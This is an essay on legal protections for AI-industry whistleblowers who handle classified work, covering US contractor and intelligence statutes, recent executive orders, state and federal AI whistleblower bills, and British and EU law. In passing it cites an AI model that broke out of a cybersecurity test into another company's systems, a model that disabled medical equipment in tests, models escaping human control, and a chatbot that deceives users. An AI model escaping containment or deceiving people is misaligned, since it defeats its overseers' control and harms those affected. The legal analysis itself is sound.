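If a company demotes an engineer after she tells the Pentagon's inspector general that it hid a military model's failed tests, she has three years to file a retaliation complaint. The inspector general then has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if she agrees to an extension. The head of the agency has another 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her, compensate her and pay her legal costs.

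If the agency head refuses, or has not decided within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company in federal court. She must show that her report contributed to the demotion. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway. That standard favors the employee. No employment contract can waive these rights.

An official's request also does not excuse the company for punishing her, unless it was a mandatory order within the official's authority. This exception could matter a great deal for cleared staff, because if the agency suspends her clearance and orders the company to take her off classified work, the company will probably not be liable for obeying. She could complain that the suspension was itself retaliation, which a separate statute and Obama's directive both forbid, but she would have to do so inside the executive branch.

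Some AI work may not involve a "contract" as these statutes use the term. The Pentagon made its 2025 deal with OpenAI through an "other transaction," an agreement that falls outside most procurement law, and it is unclear whether section 4701 covers the staff who work under one. A company that voluntarily lets the government test its models, under the framework the White House ordered in June 2026, may have no contract for that work. An employee who learned a secret benchmark result through such testing could owe the government lifelong secrecy without having any of the protections in the table.

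### A listed recipient still needs access

Both contractor statutes state that they create no right to disclose classified information. An engineer who briefs a congressional aide on a Secret test result is therefore not safe just because the law lists "a representative of a committee of Congress" as a recipient. The aide must have a clearance and a need-to-know. The same applies to the company's compliance officer, who may have neither.

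Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but the executive branch claims the right to decide which secrets they see. Since the 1990s it has argued that employees need permission before they give a member classified information. Congress has never accepted this. No court has settled the dispute, so an employee who relies on Congress's view takes a risk she would avoid by going to an inspector general.

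A cleared employee may be able to report part of the problem without revealing classified information. The fact that a company withheld a test from its customer could be unclassified even if the test result is Secret. But if she is unsure whether something is classified, SF-312 requires her to ask an authorized official, who may work for the program she wants to report.

### The gap for intelligence work

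Neither contractor statute applies to the intelligence agencies. Each also excludes a disclosure by an employee of one of those agencies' contractors if it relates to an intelligence agency's activities or is based on what the employee discovered while working on an intelligence contract.

Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon, so an engineer may mistakenly think she is on an ordinary defense contract. The first exclusion also depends on the company's other customers. In the table below, an engineer reports that an agency is using her company's model illegally.

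| What she reports | Do the contractor statutes apply? | Does the intelligence law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an Army logistics office with no intelligence role | Yes | Not needed |
| Misuse by the NSA, which she discovered on an NSA contract | No | Yes |
| Misuse by the NSA, which she discovered on an Army contract; her company also works for the NSA | No | Probably |
| The same, but her company has no intelligence contracts | Yes, if the misuse relates to a federal contract or creates a specific danger | No |

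The engineers in the last two rows learned the same fact in the same way, but only the one in the last row can ask for a jury. An AI company that signs its first intelligence contract may therefore weaken the rights of staff who never work on that contract.

Before 2018, employees of intelligence contractors had little protection against dismissal. ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts* lists their coverage under section 3234 as new that year. The definition reproduced by FindLaw covers anyone employed by a contractor of a "covered" intelligence agency and doesn't require them to work on the intelligence contract, which is why the third row says "probably." The U.S. Code excludes the FBI from this law's definition of an agency, so an engineer who adapts a model for the bureau's intelligence staff could be protected by neither system.

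Section 3234 requires the President to provide for its enforcement but gives the employee no right to sue. If her agency's inspector general rejects her complaint, she can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it, but the panel only recommends a remedy and the head of the agency decides. This is a serious weakness when the agency head approved the program the employee reported. Courts already have procedures for handling secrets in criminal cases, which partly answers the government's possible objection that a public trial might expose the program.

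A company that lies about a model's safety to get paid may also violate the False Claims Act. That law lets employees sue over retaliation without going to an inspector general first, and it has no exclusion for intelligence work. The government could still stop such a suit by claiming it would reveal state secrets.

### A program that is dangerous but lawful

An insider does not always need to show that anyone broke the law, because the category for a substantial and specific danger covers lawful conduct. Under the contractor statutes, the danger does not have to relate to a contract. The words "substantial" and "specific" are difficult to apply. To apply them, the appeals court that hears most federal employees' cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be.

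An engineer has a good claim under that standard if her agency is about to connect a model to a hospital network after the model disabled medical equipment in two tests. Her claim would be much weaker if she feared that more capable versions of the model might escape human control within a decade, because she could not say when or how the harm would occur, even though it would be far greater. The standard was designed for dangers such as unsafe buildings and contaminated medicines, and it fits the largest AI risks poorly.

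The other categories help less. An employee can't report a lawful program as a violation of law. Gross mismanagement might cover managers who ignored repeated test failures, but probably not a considered decision to accept a risk. The contractor statutes define abuse of authority as an arbitrary act inconsistent with the agency's mission, and an AI weapon that works as intended serves the Pentagon's mission. The law on federal employees also excludes most disagreements with lawful policy decisions. Congress has considered bills specifically for AI whistleblowers, partly because of these limits.

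### An "urgent concern" complaint

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence staff and contractors a formal way to bring classified problems to Congress. Despite its name, the original Act contained no protection against retaliation. The current procedure for a complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence community works as follows:

1. The employee submits a complaint about an "urgent concern."
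2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and sends it to the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The Director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the Director through the inspector general, and then follow the Director's instructions on how to do so securely.

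An urgent concern includes a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. It excludes "differences of opinion concerning public policy matters," and an official could easily apply that exclusion to a warning that a lawful AI program is too dangerous. The employee cannot ask a court to review decisions by the inspector general or the Director.

A Director can stop the process, as happened with the Ukraine complaint of August 2019. An intelligence official reported that President Trump had used his office to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department had advised him that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because it did not involve an intelligence activity under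 the Director's authority.

Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told the committees on September 9. The White House released it about two weeks later, under political pressure, and the House impeached Trump in December. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Congress has since broadened the definition of an urgent concern and appears to have given the inspector general sole authority to decide what qualifies. But the concern must still involve an intelligence activity, so a Director could raise much the same objection if a White House official ordered a civilian agency to misuse a model.

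The process can stall without an open refusal, as it did with a later complaint. In May 2025, an intelligence official accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, of restricting the circulation of an intelligence report for political reasons. The acting inspector general did not find the accusation credible, so the official was entitled to approach the committees after receiving security instructions from Gabbard. Congress did not see the complaint until February 2026, when a new inspector general let a few senior members read a redacted copy. The press revealed the complaint around the same time.

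Gabbard denied wrongdoing. The inspector general blamed the delay partly on the complaint's high classification, a government shutdown and the change of leadership in his office. The procedure required the complainant to wait for instructions from the person she had accused, even if those reasons are genuine and his predecessor was right about the accusation. Eight months would be far too long for an AI insider warning about a model that an agency plans to deploy within weeks.

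### The inspectors general since 2025

Nearly every route for classified reports depends on an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, as Reuters' *U.S. federal workers would lose whistleblower safeguards under Trump rule* recounts. The Pentagon's was among them. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that Trump could give notice and fire them again. No court appears to have reinstated any of them since.

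The inspector general offices still have career investigators, and the intelligence community's inspector general was not among those fired in January. An engineer can still file a complaint and may get a fair investigation. But inspectors general now know that a President can remove them unlawfully and have the removal stand. This matters most for complaints about senior officials, because the same inspector general may judge whether the complaint is credible, investigate any retaliation and sit on the panel that reviews it.

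Trump also fired the head of the Special Counsel's office. Reuters reported that a planned rule would end legal whistleblower protections for some senior federal employees and leave individual agencies to enforce safeguards. The government estimated that the rule would apply to 50,000 positions and finalized it in February 2026. Officials who help decide how agencies use AI are likely candidates for inclusion.

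### The November 2026 order on Congress

On November 20, 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). The order requires contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their "communications or work with the executive branch." They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a company does not comply, agencies must consider ending its contracts or barring it from future ones.

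The order does not mention employees or whistleblowers. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes the order's stated policy of preventing "uncoordinated disclosures of information pursuant to congressional requests." On an ordinary reading, the order does not cover an engineer who writes to a senator on her own initiative, because she is not the contractor and nobody requested her letter.

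Her position is less clear if a committee contacts her first. The order does not define "congressional request," and National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* warns that the term could include an inquiry from a single member. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* says it is unclear whether the order covers committee staff who approach an individual employee. Even if it does, an executive order cannot override the contractor statutes, and a company generally can't require staff to get approval before making a protected disclosure.

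The larger danger for insiders is indirect, because a company that could lose its government business has a strong reason to find out who is talking to Congress. If an official told the company to punish an employee, the company might argue that the order made this a mandatory instruction. No court has considered that argument, and it seems weak because the order gives officials power over privileged communications, not over a company's staff. The statutes protect only employees. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman points out that the statutes don't stop an agency from punishing a company that answers Congress.

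The order could keep a lot of information about AI from Congress. It probably wouldn't cover a committee's questions to a developer about a consumer chatbot, but it could cover questions about government testing of an unreleased model, because those would concern the company's work with the executive branch. The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if those conversations might reach Congress. That concern is reasonable for real deliberations, but it is a poor reason to withhold a failed safety test, which is a fact about the model and not advice to the President.

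The order's practical effect is still uncertain. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that agencies must still impose its requirements on contractors, and that the White House budget office has no deadline for its guidance. The firm adds that the order does not require contractors to get permission before appearing before Congress, or protect those that ignore a valid subpoena.

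Separately, the White House Counsel, Will Scharf, told government agencies on November 16 to get his office's approval before their employees agree to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A statute, 5 U.S.C. 7211, bars interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress, but it provides no remedy of its own, and the executive branch does not read it as permission to disclose secrets.

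### Cleared lawyers

An insider should be able to get legal advice before she chooses a route, but the limits on access to classified information apply to her lawyer too. Even if he has a clearance, the agency must agree that he has a need to know, and that may be the agency she wants to report. Her company's lawyers may already have access, but they represent the company, not her.

A lawyer without access to the classified evidence can explain the statutes, identify the right inspector general and help with the unclassified parts of a complaint, but can't judge whether that evidence supports the complaint. Andrew Bakaj, who represented the official in the Gabbard case, was reportedly not allowed to see his client's complaint.

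Courts have not given insiders a general right to a cleared lawyer. Danny Stillman, a former official at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, sued for permission to publish a book about China's nuclear program, and a trial judge ordered the government to let his lawyer read the disputed passages. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reversed the order and held that the judge should first try to decide the case by examining the material without the lawyer.

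Courts routinely arrange clearances for defense lawyers in secrecy cases so that they can see the evidence. An AI engineer may therefore find it easier to discuss a classified document with a lawyer after she has been charged with leaking it than while she is trying to report it lawfully.

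## Would the new AI whistleblower laws reach classified work?

The new AI whistleblower laws would help a cleared employee mainly when she reports to someone already authorized to receive the classified information. None of them authorizes her to disclose classified information or stops a prosecutor from charging her. California's law for staff at frontier AI developers took effect in January 2026. Congress has considered a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but appears not to have passed it as of December 2026.

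### What each law covers

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A violation of any law or regulation | A government agency; a supervisor; a colleague with power to investigate | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk"; a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general; a federal authority; a supervisor; certain colleagues | Not mentioned, but risks from lawful federal activity don't count |
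| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; some contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body; a supervisor | Not mentioned |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A government agency; company managers | Not mentioned |
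| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a danger; a security lapse | A regulator or law enforcement agency; Congress; a supervisor; certain colleagues | Not mentioned, but only "lawful" acts count |

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes section 1102.5 as the most important existing law for frontier AI staff. The section's main weakness is that it protects employees only when they report a violation of law. Suppose a company releases a model after tests show that it can give a bioweapon maker very effective help. LawAI points out that section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government unless the release broke some law.

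SB 53 fills part of this gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI criticized an earlier draft because its list didn't cover a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the final list appears to have the same flaw.

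SB 53's exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government" matters most for classified work. If the Pentagon lawfully uses a model in a way that endangers thousands of people, that use is not a catastrophic risk under the law. An engineer who objects would have to argue that the use is illegal, or that the danger comes from how her company built the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to have no whistleblower protections, so staff there depend on section 740. It is unclear how much Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, adds for whistleblowers, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already covers dangers far below California's catastrophic threshold.

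### When federal law forbids the disclosure

A state cannot authorize anyone to disclose classified information, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. California's attorney general has no right to see a Secret test result unless a federal agency gives him access. An engineer who sends him one could cite SB 53 in a dispute with her employer, since the law lists him as a recipient of whistleblower reports, but she could not use it as a defense to an Espionage Act charge.

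It is less clear whether state law would still protect her job. Neither California statute expressly requires the disclosure to be lawful, but the company would argue that federal security rules obliged it to report her and that a state cannot punish it for obeying them. That argument would probably succeed if the company's only action was to take her off classified work after the government suspended her clearance. It is weaker if the company dismissed her even though it had unclassified work she could do.

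The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011). Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, sued under California's discrimination law after the government denied him a clearance and Raytheon dismissed him. The court held that judges could not review the denial but could decide whether the company had used it as a pretext.

State law is more useful when the engineer reports to someone with lawful access to the classified information. The terms "federal authority" in SB 53 and "government agency" in section 1102.5 both plausibly include an inspector general whose staff have the right clearances. An engineer on an intelligence contract, whom the federal contractor statutes exclude, might therefore be able to sue her company in California. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the government could try to stop one by claiming that a trial would reveal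 state secrets.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill mainly as a response to AI companies' nondisclosure and severance agreements.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The existing contractor statutes have similar wording but do not list national security. The bill also covers any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, so an engineer who reports poorly guarded model weights would not have to show that anyone broke a law.

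In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) illustrate the need for the bill with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

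The bill allows up to six years to sue in some cases, but the initial complaint must follow the procedure for aviation whistleblowers, who have only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year period might miss the 90-day deadline.

The bill's greatest benefit for cleared staff may be that, unlike the contractor statutes, it does not exclude intelligence work. An engineer on a National Security Agency contract who lawfully reported a danger could bring a claim against her company before a jury, which section 3234 does not allow. Government employees who test models would probably gain nothing, because the bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government.

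### "Any lawful act"

The bill forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act," a phrase that also appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud. An engineer who gives a Secret test result to an uncleared official at a regulator has probably broken the law, so the bill would not protect her even though it lists regulators among those who can receive disclosures. If she gives the same result to a supervisor with access, the bill would probably protect her.

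The bill does not name inspectors general, although they are the safest recipients for classified reports. Their offices employ criminal investigators, so a court would probably treat them as law enforcement agencies, but a company could dispute this. The bill does list every member of Congress, but that does not settle whether the executive branch can control which secrets a member receives.

Even an engineer who reported lawfully might have trouble proving her case. She would need to show that she reasonably believed there was a danger and that her company had failed to respond appropriately. Both points might depend on classified evidence, and the bill has no procedure for handling it at the Labor Department or in court.

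The word "lawful" could also cause problems for unclassified reports, because the trade-secret immunity covers only suspected violations of law. If an employee revealed a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the employee had not acted lawfully. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, which S. 1792 does not do.

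### Why job protection is not immunity

A law against retaliation restricts what an employer can do to an insider, but it does not stop prosecutors from bringing charges. The trade-secret immunity differs because it removes liability for the disclosure itself. Neither the state laws nor S. 1792 gives an insider comparable immunity from the Espionage Act.

In theory, a cleared engineer in California could therefore win a suit over being fired for a disclosure and still go to prison for making it. The suit could even help convict her, because to claim protection she would have to state what she disclosed, when and to whom, and prosecutors could use those statements as evidence.

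### The bill in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still pending on November 5.

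Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the bill. It is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither the amendment nor S. 1792 before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to propose them again in the new Congress.

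The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, also contained whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues praise all three proposals for protecting internal and external reports, requiring only a reasonable belief and barring forced arbitration. But they consider Grassley's bill the strongest and call the draft a substantial step forward only "to an extent."

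The draft could also have weakened state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that for three years it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, and that Trahan's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress displaced all of SB 53 without an equally broad federal protection, some California staff would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law.

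The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, eleven of which cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena reports that the safety rules for the most powerful models are in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee in September. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to displace only less strict state laws.

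### What critics would change

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support S. 1792 but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond." They argue that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This objection is especially strong for classified work, because an engineer may not be allowed to know what her company or the agency did about her warning.

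They also worry about researchers at independent organizations that test unreleased models under an agreement with the developer. The developer does not employ these researchers, so the bill would not stop it from cutting off their access to its models in retaliation. But the bill would probably still stop a researcher's own organization from firing her to please the developer, since her report does not have to be about her own employer to be protected.

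Gitau and colleagues also want to:

- protect reports of violations of state AI laws
- protect employees' shares and immigration status from retaliation
- fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation
- presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report
- protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent

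The 90-day presumption would matter in disputes like one at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. If the bill covered her objection, OpenAI would have to rebut the presumption. But an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also gain an advantage by filing a weak report.

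Protecting public disclosure is the most controversial of these changes. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal rivals' model weights by hiring their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Bullock and Arnold approve of the bill's limits for similar reasons, but acknowledge that it would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative dangers. Even Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for the bill, accept exceptions for national security and would keep the ban on revealing trade secrets publicly.

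These objections are persuasive reasons not to protect someone who publishes weights or detailed attack methods. They apply with much less force to a confidential report to a cleared official, because it gives nothing to a competitor or a foreign government.

### Wording that would keep or close the gap

Congress could keep the gap with a sentence like the ones in the contractor statutes:

> Nothing in this Act authorizes the disclosure of classified information to a person not authorized to receive it.

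This would make explicit what "lawful" already implies. But cautious employees might wrongly conclude that the Act never protects a classified report.

To close the gap for reports inside the government, Congress could add a clause such as:

> A covered individual acts lawfully if she discloses classified information by secure means to an inspector general and reasonably believes that the information shows an AI violation or AI security vulnerability. No person may be prosecuted or lose a security clearance for such a disclosure.

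The first sentence would prevent an employer from arguing that the report was unlawful. The second would provide the immunity that S. 1792 lacks. Congress would also need to require agencies to clear enough investigators for their most restricted programs, because the clause would be useless if nobody in the inspector general's office could lawfully read the report.

Adding members of the congressional intelligence committees to the clause would give her an alternative if the inspector general ignored her, but it would also revive the dispute over what employees may tell Congress. Limiting the clause to inspectors general would largely avoid that dispute but leave her dependent on officials the President can remove.

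## Would an insider in Britain or the European Union be better protected?

A person who leaks an official secret in Britain usually faces at most two years in prison per offense, compared with ten under the US Espionage Act. But neither country has a public-interest defense. An AI insider in Britain or the European Union is most clearly better protected when her information is unclassified, because employment law there can protect her even if she goes to the press. Britain and all EU countries have also signed the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court has sometimes ruled in favor of leakers, including an intelligence officer.

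### The Official Secrets Act 1989

Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, both have their headquarters in London. The main British law on leaks, the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, covers security and intelligence, defense, international relations, and information that could help people commit crimes. What prosecutors must prove depends largely on who made the disclosure.

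Members of the security and intelligence services commit an offense if they disclose anything about security or intelligence from their work without authority, even if the disclosure is harmless. The same rule binds anyone a minister has "notified", which he can do if the person's work is connected with those services and he thinks national security requires it. The notice lasts five years, and he can renew it. The Act does not require the person's consent, so a minister could put a company engineer under its strictest rule by serving her with a letter.

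For other civil servants and government contractors, prosecutors must usually show that the disclosure was damaging. A defense leak is damaging if, for example, it harms the armed forces' ability to do their work or endangers British citizens abroad, or is likely to do either. The Act's wording requires the accused to prove that she had no reason to expect damage, but in 2007 the Court of Appeal held that once she raises this defense, prosecutors must disprove it. The defendant in that case, David Keogh, was a civil servant who had leaked a record of talks between Tony Blair and George W. Bush. A jury still convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

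A journalist or other recipient commits an offense by passing on protected information that an official leaked or shared in confidence. For defense and intelligence material, this is an offense only if the disclosure is damaging and the recipient knew, or had reason to believe, that it would be. *32.1 Introduction*, an Oxford University Press companion to a media law textbook, gives this requirement as one reason prosecutors are more likely to charge the source than the journalist. The Attorney General must also approve most prosecutions.

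### Where AI staff fit

The Institute is part of a government department, so its permanent staff are civil servants. The table shows how the Act would probably treat them and others.

| Person | Likely status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Institute employee | Crown servant (the Act's term for civil servants, ministers, soldiers and police) | Damage test, unless notified |
| Researcher on loan to the Institute from a company or university | Government contractor, or Crown servant if the civil service employs her | Damage test, unless notified |
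| Company engineer on a Ministry of Defence contract | Government contractor | Damage test, unless notified |
| Company employee who gives the Institute access to an unreleased model | Unclear | Damage test or the rule for recipients |
| Company employee with no government work | Member of the public | Rule for recipients |

The fourth row is unclear because the Act defines a contractor as someone who provides "goods or services" for the government, and does not mention payment. A court could decide that free access to a model is a service. Even then, the employee would be liable under the Act only for disclosing official information, not her company's own test results, which would remain company secrets.

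Some alarming results may fall outside the Act. An Institute report that a chatbot deceives its users does not obviously concern defense, intelligence or foreign relations. A report that explains how to make the chatbot write malicious software might be covered, because it could help people commit crimes, and prosecutors would not need to prove any other damage. If the Institute got a result in confidence from a US agency, the Act lets a court infer likely damage from its confidentiality.

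### R v Shayler

David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 because he believed they revealed wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged him with three offenses under the 1989 Act. According to LCCSA's summary of *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the sections he was charged under allow no public-interest defense and are compatible with the right to free expression in Article 10 of the Convention.

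The judges reasoned that the ban on disclosure was not absolute, because Shayler could have taken his concerns to the police, a minister or other officials. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. Shayler replied that the internal channels did not work and that a court challenge was too weak because he could not reveal the material he needed to support it, according to a case summary on the legal site Casemine. The judges suggested that a specially appointed lawyer could examine very sensitive material. A jury later convicted Shayler, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

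The ruling depends heavily on official channels working. Prospect's *Why the Hillsborough law campaigners are right to be resolute* quotes Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying that MI5 had misled the High Court, as well as the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance and the commissioner who oversees it. Although that case did not involve a whistleblower, an agency that misleads its overseers could also mislead them about an insider's complaint.

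The Act also gives some people more freedom to use these channels than others. An ordinary company employee may disclose protected information to an official for the purposes of that official's work. A current government contractor needs authorization, unless the disclosure is part of her contract work and breaks no official restriction. She would probably not commit an offense by making a confidential report to the police about a defense project, because such a report would rarely be damaging. But if a minister has notified her, reporting intelligence material can be an offense even if it does no damage.

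### The rejected reforms

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform, made 33 recommendations in *Protection of Official Data* (2020). They included an independent commissioner to receive complaints from people covered by the Act and, as a last resort, a public-interest defense. The accused would have to prove that both the disclosure and the way she made it were in the public interest.

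Other recommendations would have made prosecution easier. Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure* reports that the Commission wanted to stop requiring proof of damage in cases against public servants and focus on their state of mind instead. It also wanted a higher maximum sentence.

In May 2021 the government rejected the proposed defense. It argued that a leaker could rarely judge whether the benefit outweighed the risk, and that a court could reject her argument only after the damage was done. Rozenberg, a legal journalist who sat on the Commission's board, called this response "predictable apoplexy." The government's objection resembles the main one to US proposals for such a defense, but it does not apply to the commissioner, who would have heard complaints in private.

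The government then dropped reform of the 1989 Act. The Home Office's *Legislation to counter state threats (hostile state activity) consultation* (2022) promised to keep the damage test and update guidance on safe ways to report. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Marks of Henley-on-Thames* (2023) records a 2023 amendment to the National Security Bill in which members of the House of Lords proposed a public-interest defense, but the final Act contains none. In March 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government was not considering any reform to protect people who break secrecy laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026).

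### When a foreign power is involved

The *National Security Act 2023* replaced Britain's older spying laws but left the 1989 Act in force. A person who discloses protected information can get life in prison if she has a purpose that she knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and she meets the "foreign power condition." She meets it if she acts for a foreign power and knows or ought to know this, or if she intends to benefit one. Under the same condition, disclosing a trade secret, which could easily include model weights, carries up to 14 years even without a prejudicial purpose.

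The Home Office considered a broader test that would have covered conduct "capable of benefitting" a foreign power, but decided that such a test could criminalize legitimate journalism. An engineer who gives the results of a failed safety test to a British newspaper therefore does not meet the condition just because foreign spies will read the article.

"Foreign power" includes friendly governments, so a DeepMind employee who secretly sent her company's trade secrets to a US agency, intending to help it, could meet the condition. Prosecution seems unlikely if she only wanted to warn the agency about a danger, but the Act has no exception for warnings to allies.

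### Keeping the job

The Employment Rights Act 1996 is often more useful to a British AI insider than state law is to one in California. It protects workers, including many contractors, who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. The Act also overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent a protected disclosure.

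British whistleblowing law can even protect a disclosure to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she must also have told her employer first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

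A disclosure loses this protection if the worker commits an offense by making it. A worker who breaks the Official Secrets Act can therefore lose her job as well as be imprisoned, even if she exposed a crime. If prosecutors have not charged her, an employment tribunal may have to decide whether she broke the Act. Under the damage test in the 1989 Act, a civil servant whose defense leak was not damaging may have committed no offense, and could then keep her employment protection. Staff of MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ have no protection under these whistleblowing rules.

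### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which Article 87 applies to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive requires member states to forbid retaliation against employees, former employees, contractors and others who report through the proper channels. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed that this was necessary to expose the breach.

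An insider can go public if the authorities do not act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These rules are much more generous than the US trade-secret immunity, which never covers disclosures to the press.

But the directive doesn't affect national laws on classified information, so a member state can still prosecute someone who reveals classified evidence that a company broke the AI Act. In France, home of the AI developer Mistral, a person entrusted with a national defense secret can get up to seven years in prison for disclosing it.

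Article 2 of the AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A failure of a model that only steers army drones therefore cannot infringe the Act. If the same system also serves civilian customers, the Act can apply to that use. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model may also have duties under the Act if it sells the model in the EU. Most research and testing before a model reaches the market is exempt as well, so a report about a dangerous unreleased model could fall outside the Act.

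### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights can protect a discloser where these laws do not. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it ruled for Iacob Guja, a press officer whom the prosecutor general's office had dismissed for giving a newspaper letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors. The court considered six questions:

1. Did the person have an effective alternative to going public?
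2. How strong was the public interest in the information?
3. Was the information authentic?
4. Did the person act in good faith?
5. How much harm did the disclosure cause, compared with its public benefit?
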